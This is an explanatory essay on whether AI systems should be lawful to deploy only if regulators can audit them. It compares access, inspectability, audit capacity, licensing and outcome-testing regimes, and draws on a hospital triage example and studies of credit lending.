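# Should AI Be Lawful to Deploy Only If Regulators Can Audit It?

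## What the rule would require

The audit condition is a proposed legal rule that nobody may deploy an AI system unless its regulator can audit it. An audit is an independent check of a system, and of how its makers built it, against stated requirements. The regulator is whichever public body is responsible for checking that the system meets the law, such as a medicines agency, a bank supervisor or a data protection authority. A regulator that polices products already on sale ordinarily has to find a fault before it can act. Under the audit condition, a regulator could act if it had no way of finding out whether a system was faulty.

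In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to the US Senate's leaders asking for mandatory, independent audits of advanced models and more examination of them before deployment (ARI, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills now before Congress. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This comes close to the audit condition, and would meet it if the authority had to withhold approval from any model it could not audit.

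### A triage model that the supervisor cannot examine

Suppose a hospital buys a model to sort emergency patients. A nurse enters a patient's age, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and a line or two about the complaint, and the model returns a score from one (see at once) to five (can wait). *Annex III* to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. The regulator wants to know whether the scores are accurate, and whether some groups of patients wait longer than others who are just as ill. If its inspectors visit and can't find out, the audit condition forbids the hospital to switch the model on.

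That outcome can have three quite different causes.

One obstacle to an audit is a lack of access, meaning the legal right and the practical means to see a system, its data and its records. Suppose the vendor's model is a points table that a nurse could work through on paper, the vendor has kept every record, and the supervisor employs good statisticians. Inspectors would still lack access if the vendor claimed trade secrecy and let them only enter invented patients and read the scores. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes a similar real case. US courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and its maker keeps the formula secret. Journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what later happened and found that, among people who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often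 as white ones. The company disputed the charge of bias. Outsiders without access could measure the disparity but could not trace it to a particular input or weight, and the argument over what it meant dragged on.

The system itself may also be at fault. A system is inspectable if its makers built it so that a competent outsider with access can establish whether it meets the requirements. Suppose the triage vendor grants full access and the supervisor sends its best people, but they find a large neural network and very few records. Nobody wrote down which hospitals supplied the training cases, or exactly what the developers trained the network to predict. The second gap is more dangerous. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes healthcare algorithms that predict the cost of treatment without bias, but whose users treat predicted cost as a measure of how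 ill someone is. Minority patients have had less access to care, so less money has been spent on them and they appear healthier than they are. An auditor who cannot discover what the triage model predicts could miss the same error, because the model would look fair on the developers' own measure.

Shen and colleagues studied this kind of failure by itself. They assumed an ample supply of qualified experts and, using two checklists for governments that buy AI, one Canadian and one from the World Economic Forum, asked how much those experts could verify. They found large gaps. For example, experts could measure how often human annotators disagreed about the labels in a set of traffic images, but had no settled way to tell what a given level of disagreement meant for a self-driving car whose vision system was trained on those images. Some of these technical gaps have probably narrowed since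 2023, but that doesn't affect the argument Shen and colleagues drew from them. They argued that a requirement can't protect anyone if nobody can check it, so developers must make systems that are "designed to be regulatable".

The remaining cause is the supervisor's lack of audit capacity, meaning that it has too little staff, skill, computing power or time for audits, or inadequate tools. Even if the vendor has a simple model, complete records and a cooperative attitude, a supervisor with two inspectors and a queue of forty hospitals would still have no answer. More staff might not be enough. Verma and colleagues cite a study that interviewed 35 auditors about their tools and concluded that the many tools available do not yet support the purposes of an audit in practice.

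A legislature can fix a lack of access by passing a statute. Only the developer can make a system inspectable, and doing so from the start is much easier than reconstructing records later. The supervisor's capacity to audit depends mostly on public money. A bare rule that "the supervisor must be able to audit" treats these cases alike and keeps the vendor of the triage model off the market in all of them.

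### Auditability, transparency and explainability

Verma and colleagues distinguish between transparency, explainability and auditability, which people often treat as synonyms. Transparency means that information about a system's design, data and use is available. Explainability means making the system's decisions understandable to people. Auditability is the capacity of a system and the processes around it to undergo a systematic, independent evaluation against preset standards, "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable".

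Auditability needs its own name because a system can be entirely explainable while its effects go unnoticed until somebody audits them. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student grants agency used simple rules to select students for fraud checks, based on their type of education, their age and the distance between their address and their parents'. Anyone could have explained a decision. But the rules indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background, and it took outside auditors, working with the agency's own data and documents, to demonstrate this. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. Verma and colleagues count this among their examples of auditability done right, which is generous, since the finding came after the rules had been in use for more than a decade.

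Regulators can sometimes audit a system that nobody can explain. Suppose the law requires the triage model to put at least 95% of heart attacks in its two most urgent categories. A supervisor with trustworthy patient records can check that without understanding any of the model's scores. But if the law entitles each patient to know why they had to wait, a network that nobody can explain fails, whatever its test results. Whether a system can be audited therefore depends on what the law requires of it, and a legislature that adopts the audit condition without settling those requirements has left most of the rule unwritten. Verma and colleagues list the lack of explainability among the significant barriers to auditing, so the two ideas are harder to separate in practice than in definition.

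Transparency also differs from auditability because an audit can draw on material that can't be published. The hospital could post a description of its model online, but not the patient records a reader would need to verify it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about the most capable general-purpose models, since many of the details that bear on safety are confidential for good reason and take expertise to interpret. It proposes that auditors see the confidential material under secure conditions and publish conclusions others can rely on, much as financial auditors do.

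### Two weaker rules

Much existing law imposes a duty to cooperate with inspectors, which is different from the audit condition, though the two are easily confused. The European Commission's *Article 74* page gives the AI Act's version of this duty, as amended to July 2026. Supervisors get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, so far as their tasks require it. They get the source code only on a reasoned request, if they need it to assess whether the system conforms to the Act and if checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. These are real powers, but a triage vendor who hands over everything on the list has done its duty even if the inspectors can't understand the material, and their failure to understand it is not in itself a ground for taking the model out of use. Outside checks before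 sale don't fill this gap because, as Verma and colleagues note, the Act requires an external audit only for certain high-risk systems, and the developers of most others certify themselves.

A duty to pass a test is weaker in a different respect. The supervisor picks, say, 10,000 past emergency cases and a minimum score, and a model that reaches the score may go on sale. The audit condition would also require that the supervisor can investigate the score, such as by checking whether the test cases resemble this hospital's patients, whether the vendor trained on them, and how many earlier versions failed. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information about AI models seldom settles such questions, including whether a developer softened or withheld bad results. One clear advantage of the test is that a vendor can know in advance what would count as passing, while it is harder to say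 in advance what would satisfy a supervisor that it is "able to audit" a model.

### Before deployment or after it

The audit condition is a form of permission: the model stays out until the supervisor is satisfied. The alternative is enforcement, under which the hospital deploys the model at its own risk and the supervisor must act to stop it. The two can apply identical standards of accuracy and fairness. They come apart when the supervisor does not know whether the model meets the standards, because under one arrangement its ignorance keeps the model out and under the other it leaves the model running. (A permission regime with a deadline can flip this, if the law treats silence as consent.)

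What a supervisor can learn also depends on when it acts. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) divides a model's life into three stages, separated by training and deployment. Before training, a supervisor can restrict what goes into the model, for instance by barring a patient's postcode, but there is no model to examine yet. Between training and deployment, it can examine the model and the data used to build it. It can also run the model on stored cases, or on a simulated winter with twice the usual influenza, though it cannot know which patients will actually arrive. After deployment, it has real outcomes, but these reflect understaffed shifts, a bad epidemic and nurses who overrule the score, as well as the model's errors. A supervisor that judges the vendor on deaths in the waiting room may therefore punish it for events outside its control.

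The middle stage hardly exists for human decisions, as Gillis and colleagues point out. A hospital can't test a new triage nurse on 10,000 past patients before the first shift. This is a good reason to think that checks before deployment are more useful for algorithms than for people.

Gillis and colleagues then add that a rule can govern one stage while regulators check compliance at another. In their example, a lender chooses between a risky and a conservative policy for granting loans, and the economy then turns out well or badly. The risky policy is worth 5 to the regulator in good times and −1 in bad times, while the conservative policy is worth 2 in both. The lender earns 6 in good times and 2 in bad times from the risky policy, and 4 and 1 from the conservative one, so it always prefers the risky policy. A quarter of the time, the training data show that bad times are certain. Otherwise,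 good times have a two-thirds chance. The regulator wants the lender to choose the conservative policy only when the data show that bad times are coming. An audit that can establish what the data showed costs the regulator *c*.

| Regime | Regulator's expected payoff | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky policy before training | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty for bad outcomes | 2 | 2.5 |
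| Audit before deployment | 2.75 − *c* | 3.75 |
| Same standard, audit only after risky lending meets bad times | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 3.75 |

The heavy penalty does no better than the ban because it frightens the lender away from risk even when the data are promising. An audit before deployment lets the regulator allow risk in just those cases. They arise three quarters of the time and give the regulator an expected 3. Otherwise it gets 2, so the average is 2.75. The last row reaches the same lending decisions with fewer audits. The regulator audits only when a lender took the risk and bad times followed, which happens a quarter of the time, and the threat of an audit deters the lender from taking risks when the data are unpromising. On these numbers, an audit before deployment beats having no rule only if *c* is below 0.75, while the deferred audit does so for any *c* below 3. Gillis and colleagues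 acknowledge that a milder penalty for bad outcomes could also steer the lender correctly here, although it may fail once a lender can hope that a bad sign will prove wrong.

The deferred audit is a weaker argument against the audit condition than it first appears, because it assumes that the regulator can establish afterward what the lender knew and chose. That is impossible if the lender kept no records or the regulator is not allowed to see them. The deferred audit also assumes that penalties can be severe enough to deter, and that society can tolerate the harm that triggers the audit. The assumption about harm is easier to accept for bad loans than for patients with undiagnosed sepsis.

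The word "able" in the audit condition has two readings. On the strict reading, the supervisor completes an audit before it gives permission. On the looser one, it checks only that it could audit the triage model whenever it had cause to, by confirming that the records exist, that the law gives it access to them, and that it has people who can read them. It saves the full audit for when something looks wrong. The looser reading is much cheaper and keeps most of what the deferred audit needs to work.

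Neither reading requires the supervisor to understand everything. Gillis and colleagues also consider a regulator who gets only a simplified description of the lender's policy. The regulator needs that description only to distinguish the risky policy from the rest. If it lumps the risky and conservative policies together, it is useless, however accurate it is in other respects. Similarly, a report that the triage model agrees with experienced nurses 97% of the time could be true and still conceal the patients the supervisor is worried about.

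### What people disagree about

Much of the dispute concerns what counts as an audit. Verma and colleagues distinguish audits of a system's outputs from audits of how the company behind it governs its work. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including its security and the models it uses only internally. They define four levels of assurance, and only at the top level could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them in some important way. They say the upper two levels are not yet feasible. A law requiring either of those levels would keep every frontier model off the market today, while a law requiring the lowest level would require roughly the best of current practice.

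People also disagree about who must be able to do the auditing. The audit condition names the supervisor, but a supervisor might be allowed to rely on audits by others. The EU already lets notified bodies, private organisations that a member state authorises, certify some products before sale. In the United States, according to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verification organisations. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, partly so that safety does not depend entirely on the expertise and agility of governments. Private auditors would ease the shortage of capacity, but having the audited companies pay them would create a problem, so Brundage and colleagues want other ways of paying them explored urgently.

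The hardest disagreement is over who should bear the harm when nobody can do the audit. Barring the triage model would harm the vendor and any patients whose heart attacks it would have caught, who could never be identified, while allowing it would harm the patients it wrongly tells to wait. It seems fair for the vendor to suffer if it never kept the necessary records, but it is much less obvious that the vendor or the patients should suffer because the supervisor has only two inspectors.

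## The case for refusing systems that supervisors cannot inspect

Supporters of the audit condition think a developer should keep a system off the market until the supervisor can inspect it. At its strongest, their argument starts from the idea that a right or a safety rule means little if nobody can detect a breach. Breaches are hard to detect in an opaque model, whose outputs a person cannot trace to reasons they can check. The developer chose to build such a model, or to keep a simpler one secret, and profits from the choice. Supporters hold that whoever takes a risk for profit should bear its consequences, so the burden should fall on the developer when nobody can do the audit.

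A House of Lords committee came close to this position in *AI in the UK* (2018). It accepted that full technical transparency, which would let experts understand how a system was put together, might be impossible for some systems and unhelpful in many cases. But it thought that regulators in safety-critical fields must have the power to insist on more transparent forms of AI, even if these are less powerful or accurate. The committee also said that deploying an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life is unacceptable unless the system can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Deep neural networks, which process information through many layers, could not yet do this, and the committee accepted that some uses of them might have to wait.

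The human rights commissioner of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, has taken a similar position. *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (2019), by Dunja Mijatović, then the commissioner, recommended against using systems that nobody can hold to proper standards of transparency and accountability. Her more specific follow-up, *Human rights by design* (2023), recommended that a public authority should not buy or use an AI system if it cannot effectively assess the system's impact on human rights, for instance because the vendor withholds information.

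### Undetected breaches

The less often a supervisor catches violations, the larger the fine needed to deter them. Suppose the vendor of the hospital triage model could save €2 million by never checking whether the model makes some groups of patients wait longer. If the supervisor catches this omission with probability *p* and imposes a fine *F*, the vendor's expected loss is *pF*. A vendor that cares only about money will do the check if *pF* is more than €2 million. If the supervisor catches half of all offenders, any fine above €4 million is enough. If it catches one in two hundred, the fine has to exceed €400 million, which few sellers of hospital software could pay. The legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, argue that companies already treat small fines for misusing AI as a cost of doing business.

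Opacity lowers *p*, but rarely to zero, because people can sometimes detect a breach in a system they can't inspect. ProPublica's journalists measured the disparities in COMPAS's scores without seeing the formula. A court in Bologna found that a food-delivery company's algorithm indirectly discriminated against riders, although the company had not disclosed how it worked.

Outsiders can detect only some harms this way, though. A patient who waits too long can't tell that patients from another group wait less. Suppose the triage model wrongly tells 5% of one group to wait and 7% of another. A statistician would need about 2,200 patients from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With access to old records, the supervisor could run that test before the model is used on patients; otherwise, somebody has to collect the cases after the harm has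 happened. The Council of Europe's commissioner took the small number of legal complaints about AI as a sign that many harms go unreported. This is plausible, but there would also be few complaints if there were few breaches.

Malgieri and Pasquale add that a supervisor who discovers a problem late may have no good options, because people may have come to depend on the system. They point to Italy, where the data protection authority acted in early 2023 against ChatGPT and Replika, an app that offers an artificial companion. In their account, many users suffered emotional distress as a result. The press reports they cite for this distress cover only Replika, so the evidence for ChatGPT is weak. Their general point is still a good one, and it applies to hospitals too. A hospital that has reorganised its emergency department around a triage model can't simply switch it off when an inspector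 finds a fault.

### Whether developers choose opacity

Some opacity is a choice. A vendor that hides a model consisting of a points table benefits from the secrecy and could publish the table at any time. The Council of Europe's commissioner found that trade secrets still kept courts and regulators from information they needed. She also complained that private companies often promote the idea that AI is too inscrutable to regulate.

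Opacity is harder to call a choice when it comes from complexity. Witnesses told the House of Lords committee that many AI systems are no harder to understand than conventional software, but that even the developers of deep learning systems can't always be sure which factors led to a decision. Publishing the source code would not necessarily reveal them. The committee compared these systems with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests. Decision trees can be faster and easier to understand, and they usually need less data, but a deep network can be more accurate if it has the right data. A developer who picks the network for its accuracy, which benefits patients as well as the developer, gets the opacity as a side effect.

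The accusation that the developer chose opacity for profit is therefore most convincing when an interpretable model, one whose reasoning a person can follow, would have been as accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A developer gives up no accuracy under this rule, so it's difficult to see what users could lose.

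The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson argued in a conference talk that the law should favour the simplest kind of AI that does the job, according to InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency* (2026). This principle would rule out more of the complex models than Rudin's would, because a simple model can do the job without performing as well as a complex one.

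Suppose the points table puts 95.5% of heart attacks into the two most urgent categories and the neural network 97%, so both meet the earlier requirement of 95%. Rudin's rule allows the network, because the table doesn't perform as well. Bryson's principle favours the table, if meeting the legal minimum counts as doing the job. With the table, 45 of every 1,000 patients with heart attacks would miss urgent treatment, 15 more than with the network. The House of Lords committee's proposal would also let a regulator insist on the table, and the committee set no limit on how much accuracy a regulator could give up. How often regulators would face this choice depends on how much less accurate interpretable models are, which varies with the task.

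Rudin's rule also leaves open who has to show that no interpretable model does as well. A supervisor would have to build a rival model, probably from the vendor's own data, and a vendor would have little reason to try hard to build one. Neither Rudin's rule nor Bryson's principle would guarantee that a supervisor can audit a system. A points table is easy to read, but if nobody knows which hospitals supplied the cases behind it, an inspector can't tell whether it suits the patients at the hospital using it.

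A small company may build its triage product on a large developer's model and know little more about that model than the hospital does. Bryson thinks a company is responsible for what it sells and shouldn't deliver a product if it can't tell whether the outputs are acceptable. It should have a contract that lets it recover damages from its supplier, as a carmaker does when a bought-in part is defective. Such a contract handles compensation reasonably well, as long as the supplier is solvent. But an audit needs information, and a small company may lack the bargaining power to get a large developer's training records.

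### The burden of proof

Ordinary enforcement leaves the supervisor to prove a breach, while a licensing system makes the vendor prove that it meets the requirements. Any gap in the evidence then counts against the vendor, which gives it a reason to keep records that only it can keep. This argument for refusal holds even if the vendor never intended its system to be opaque, because it requires only that the vendor can produce the evidence more easily than anyone else.

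Malgieri and Pasquale want the law to presume that a high-risk AI system is unlawful until a public authority licenses it. To get a licence, the developer would have to show, before sale, that the system meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. The authority could keep checking through regular audits or licence renewals, because a company might promise to meet a standard and later abandon it.

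Malgieri and Pasquale model their proposal on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with its principles. They read this duty as a presumption that automated decisions are illegal unless the organisation justifies them. That reading is ambitious, because a duty to demonstrate compliance is weaker than a ban on starting without permission. They also acknowledge that the GDPR doesn't require prior authorisation for high-risk processing.

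Malgieri and Pasquale distinguish justification from explanation. An explanation gives the reasons for a model's decision, for example that a triage model gave a patient a score of four because the patient's pulse and temperature were normal. A justification requires proof that the model's decisions meet a standard from outside the model. For the same patient, this might be evidence that people who receive a four rarely turn out to be seriously ill, in every group the hospital treats. An opaque model could in principle pass much of this test, although Malgieri and Pasquale want the justification to include explanations wherever developers can provide them.

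A licence could also depend on what a company intends to do with a system. Malgieri and Pasquale describe research on people who searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease. Their mouse movements showed tiny tremors that only machine learning could detect. The authority could license a health service to use this finding for early diagnosis, and refuse a company that meant to discriminate against the people it identified. Both might run the same model, so an inspector who examined only the model would have no reason to treat them differently.

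Malgieri and Pasquale called the EU's draft AI Act a "timid" version of what they wanted. They objected that its checks before sale covered only a fixed list of systems, did not mention fairness and produced documents that the public could not see. If anything, they were too generous, because they described these checks as the work of assessment bodies under public oversight, whereas the developers of most high-risk systems certify themselves under the Act.

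### Costs that fall on patients

Refusing an opaque system can also hurt people other than its developer, even if the developer deserves the loss. The British government made this objection in its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). Ministers agreed that transparency mattered, but warned that too much emphasis on it could deter the use of AI in health and so "deny patients access to an important component of their care". The health department thought the committee's recommendation was too broad. It expected many of the most important medical uses, including diagnosis, to rely on deep learning, and feared disruption to programmes already under way.

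Its alternative was to use techniques that reduce or get around the black box problem. One technique explains how much weight an algorithm gives each input. Another, the counterfactual, states what would have had to be different for the result to change. For example, the triage model might have given a patient a two instead of a four if their blood pressure had been 30 points lower. This could help a nurse who doubts a score, but it wouldn't show a supervisor whether twos and fours go to the right patients.

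The government was right that refusing a good model harms patients. But it did not estimate how many patients would lose care or how much they would lose, and the health department had its own programmes to protect. The government's objection also assumes that the model is good, and much of the evidence needed to establish that is what a supervisor would ask for in an audit. The objection is therefore a weak defence of a model that nobody has been able to check, and is strongest when a supervisor demands explanations of how a model works after doctors have already demonstrated its benefits.

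Britain has since kept to enforcement after the fact. In a November 2025 answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government relied on general data protection law, under which the Information Commissioner's Office can investigate and penalise organisations. That month, a minister declined to confirm when any AI bill would come, according to Hansard (2025).

Another way to decide who should bear the risk is to ask whether money can repair the harm. Chris Reed, a law professor who gave evidence to the House of Lords committee, thought society could sometimes accept a system that nobody can explain in advance, if its benefits are large and its owner can compensate anyone it injures. He would still require transparency where fundamental rights are at risk. Malgieri and Pasquale likewise hold that some wrongs are too serious for later compensation. On this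 test, the case for refusal is much stronger for a triage system than for a program that recommends films, with consumer lending somewhere in between.

The burden-of-proof argument no longer supports refusing a system once the vendor has supplied complete records. If the supervisor has too few inspectors to read them, refusal gives the vendor no incentive, because it has nothing left to do. Refusing the system in that case needs a different justification.

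### Explanations for patients, evidence for supervisors

People who favour refusal also disagree about who needs to understand the system. The House of Lords committee's demand for an explanation mainly served the person affected by a decision, while its proposed power to insist on transparent AI served regulators. It recognised that the owner of a self-driving car may want to know why it took a certain route, but an accident investigator needs far more detail about why it crashed.

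A supervisor can sometimes audit a model that nobody can explain. The committee's demand for explanations would block such a model even after it had passed an audit. That demand is therefore separate from the audit condition, and a legislature that wanted both protections would have to write both into law.

The Council of Europe's commissioner was mostly concerned with evidence for public bodies. Her rule on impact assessments makes the buyer responsible for checking, so it would bind a public hospital but not a private clinic that used the same model. She thought governments could regulate AI without everyone understanding it in detail, just as they regulate cars and financial markets even though most people aren't engineers or economists.

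Bryson asks for the least insight into the model. According to InfoQ, Bryson said nobody is going to audit what each neuron in a network is doing. Audits under EU law examine the company's process: whether it followed best practice, what tests it ran and how it knew the product was ready for release. On this view, transparency is only a means of holding companies to account. A neural network with a well-documented history could pass such an audit, so the audit condition conflicts much less with deep learning. But a company can follow every recommended step and still produce a model that sends the wrong patients to the waiting room.

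These differences affect what a supervisor must be able to do. An inspector who reviews a company's testing records needs less equipment and time than one who must retest the model on thousands of cases, yet few supporters of refusal say what capacity they have in mind. The Lords committee wanted regulators to have a new power over technology it considered hard to understand, but saw no need to create an AI regulator, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* summary notes. The commissioner warned that data protection authorities, to which many European governments had turned, would rarely have the necessary technical expertise or broad knowledge of human rights. She asked for well-resourced supervisors with staff from several disciplines, but did not say how many people or what tools would be enough.

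Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that applicants pay for their licences, much as drug companies' fees help to fund the US Food and Drug Administration. A supervisor's budget would then grow with the number of applications it receives. They would begin with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, perhaps with systems that affect more than a million people, and extend the regime gradually. They don't want to exempt small companies altogether, because a start-up that scores students can do serious harm. They leave for later work an estimate of the resources the first licensing authority would need and a fuller account of the grounds on which it could refuse a licence.

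## The case for judging test results instead of inner workings

Some experts think a regulator doesn't need to know how a model works, so long as the model performs well. Seven researchers at the University of Edinburgh took this position in written evidence to the House of Lords committee. They considered the decisions of deep learning systems "completely unintelligible" and thought it more feasible to focus on outcomes. They suggested that regulators should license a critical AI system only if it passes "a set of standardised tests", whatever mechanism it uses.

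They propose requiring AI systems to pass a test before deployment. Under this rule, a regulator could not favor a points table over a neural network on the grounds that the table is easier to read, though the committee wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to have that power.

The Edinburgh group was also among the witnesses who thought it unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than human decisions, which can be illogical or impenetrable too. The comparison is fair up to a point, since a hospital can't inspect a nurse's reasoning either. But there is a good reason to test models much more thoroughly than nurses, because a model's blind spot recurs in every hospital that buys it instead of affecting only one nurse's patients.

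Testing can also provide a kind of explanation after something goes wrong. Chris Reed, the law professor who gave evidence to the committee, distinguished between systems whose decision process people can explain in advance and systems whose process they can discover only by testing them in the same circumstances. If the triage model tells a patient with sepsis to wait, an investigator could rerun the case with different inputs to see which changes would have led to different advice. This would require the original inputs and the same version of the model, so even a regime based on test results has to require some record-keeping.

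### Precedents in medicine and administrative law

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and psychiatrists still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. When knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, London thinks evidence of a tool's accuracy can matter more than an explanation of how it works.

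A persuasive mechanism can even mislead. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often precede sudden death, so in the 1980s many cardiologists prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths.

However, a drug trial measures what happens to patients, while a test on stored cases measures only whether a model's answers match the records. A triage model could do well on 10,000 old cases and still cause harm if nurses stopped looking closely at anyone with a score of four. The analogy with medicine therefore supports trials in working hospitals more than the standardised tests the Edinburgh researchers had in mind.

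The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a technology think tank, argued that opacity is a disadvantage only when the context of a decision requires an explanation. It pointed out that the complexity making a model opaque also helps it solve difficult problems. It did not, however, want to exempt opaque models from oversight.

People especially expect reasons for government decisions. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr concluded that US agencies could comfortably use machine learning without breaking the rules of administrative and constitutional law, including the duty to give reasons. They argued that an agency can justify its use of an algorithm by explaining what goal it set, what data it used and how it verified that the algorithm performs well, without explaining how the algorithm combined a person's characteristics to reach a result. Their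 argument concerns what the law permits agencies to do with their own algorithms, and a legislature could still demand more from private vendors.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is more worried about opacity. He argues that accountability depends on what he calls "scrutability", because courts, Congress and the public can't meaningfully review or contest government action unless they can understand it and identify who is responsible for it. A good test result doesn't make a decision scrutable. If a model is right 97% of the time, someone who loses a disability benefit still doesn't know why. The issue affects many decisions. Caputo cites a federal inventory of 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of which agencies classed as high-impact.

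Yet Caputo's remedy relies heavily on testing. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. If an update to a model amounted to changing the rule it applies, the agency would have to follow a new legal procedure. Under "deference to audit", judges would check that an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise. Agencies could often reuse one evaluation across many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

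Caputo complains that courts have increasingly checked procedure instead of substance. Deferring to audits could repeat this problem, because a judge might confirm only that an audit took place. The proposal is still closer to Coglianese and Lehr's position than its premise suggests. It would let agencies use opaque models based on evidence of their performance, as long as outsiders can examine that evidence.

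### What a regulator loses by insisting on simple models

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) uses a mathematical model to compare two policies. Under one, the regulator allows only models simple enough for it to understand completely. Under the other, it allows complex models but audits a simplified description of them.

In their model, a firm builds a function that takes a person's characteristics, *x*, and forecasts an outcome, such as whether they will repay a loan. The firm wants the smallest average squared error, so its ideal forecast, *F(x)*, is the true average outcome for people with those characteristics. The regulator has a different ideal, *R(x)*. It might want, for example, forecasts that hold up in a recession or differ less between racial groups.

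In the model, the regulator can't process the firm's whole forecasting function, so it sees only the coefficients from a linear regression of the firm's forecasts on a few variables. The regulator decides what those coefficients must be, and the firm may then use any function that produces them. Blattner and colleagues prove that the firm will comply with the regulator on the part of the function that the regression captures and use its own preferred forecasts for the rest, so any disagreement that the regression doesn't capture remains.

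If the regulator allows only simple models, it controls the entire function, but it loses the accuracy that a more complex model could have provided. Auditing a complex model is better for the regulator if and only if

E[(F(x) − R(x) − A(x))²] < E[(R(x) − S(x))²]

Here E is the average over everyone the model scores. *A(x)* is the combination of audited variables that comes closest to the disagreement *F(x)* − *R(x)*, and *S(x)* is the simple model that comes closest to the regulator's ideal. The left side is therefore the disagreement the audit misses, and the right side is what the regulator gives up by requiring a simple model.

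Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with a lender that knows whether each applicant has defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on their home. People with such a credit line are more likely to repay in good times and less likely in bad times. The lender cares about the average across good and bad times, while the regulator cares about bad times. The numbers below are invented, with the four kinds of applicant equally common.

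| Applicant | Lender's ideal | Regulator's ideal | Simple model using only past default | Complex model, audit of past default | Complex model, audit of credit lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default, no credit line | 75% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| No default, credit line | 85% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Default, no credit line | 55% | 65% | 60% | 55% | 65% |
| Default, credit line | 65% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 55% |
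| Distance from regulator's ideal | 10 points | 0 | 5 points | 10 points | 0 |

An audit of past default compares the lender's average forecasts for people who have and haven't defaulted. These are 60% and 80%, exactly what the regulator wants, so the lender passes. The regulator would do better to ban the complex model, because this would keep the lender from using credit lines at all, and so from misusing them.

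An audit of credit lines shows the problem. The lender forecasts an average of 75% for people with a credit line and 65% for people without one, and the regulator wants those averages swapped. The lender complies fully by lowering every forecast in the first group by 10 points and raising every forecast in the second by 10. Blattner and colleagues call this kind of audit "targeted".

Many general-purpose explanation tools list the variables that account for most of a model's behaviour. Blattner and colleagues prove that a regulator does better with the variables that best predict its disagreement with the firm. A regulator worried about racial disparities should audit the variables that best predict an applicant's race, even if they predict repayment poorly.

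The simple model is better when it loses little accuracy, or when the disagreement is large and a few variables can't capture it. Gillis and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, add that audits before deployment are less useful if the regulator can't observe what the training data showed and had little idea of it beforehand. They think concerns about existential risk from AI often involve several of these conditions. This limits how far the result applies to the most capable general-purpose models, because a regulator can't target an audit at a disagreement it hasn't thought of.

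Sometimes the two sides want the same forecasts but care about different people. Suppose the triage vendor tuned its model on mostly young patients and the hospital treats mostly old ones. A fully flexible model can give each kind of patient the best available forecast, so there is no conflict. With a simple model, the vendor has to compromise between the two groups and would favour the young patients who dominate its sample. Requiring simplicity would therefore create a conflict. This result assumes that every kind of patient at the hospital also appears in the vendor's population, and that the vendor has enough data on each.

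### Evidence from credit card lending

Blattner and colleagues tested their theory on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's complex model used 518 variables to predict whether a borrower would default within two years. The simple models were linear regressions on five variables. The regulator's audits also looked at five, either those that best predicted repayment (a general audit) or those that best predicted the disagreement (a targeted audit).

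In one experiment, the regulator wanted a smaller difference between minority applicants and everyone else. Blattner and colleagues measured this difference as the gap in approval rates, assuming that the lender approved anyone with a forecast of at least 85%. In the other experiment, the regulator cared only about a recession, while the lender gave it a weight of 20%. To simulate the recession, Blattner and colleagues added 50,000 people whose card applications had recently failed and assumed that all of them would default in bad times and none in good times.

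| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Forecast error in the first experiment | Forecast error in a recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.55 | 0.0934 | 0.1778 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.87 | 0.1025 | 0.1564 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1031 | 0.1555 |
| Simple, designed by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 | 0.1959 |
| Simple, designed by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 | 0.1752 |

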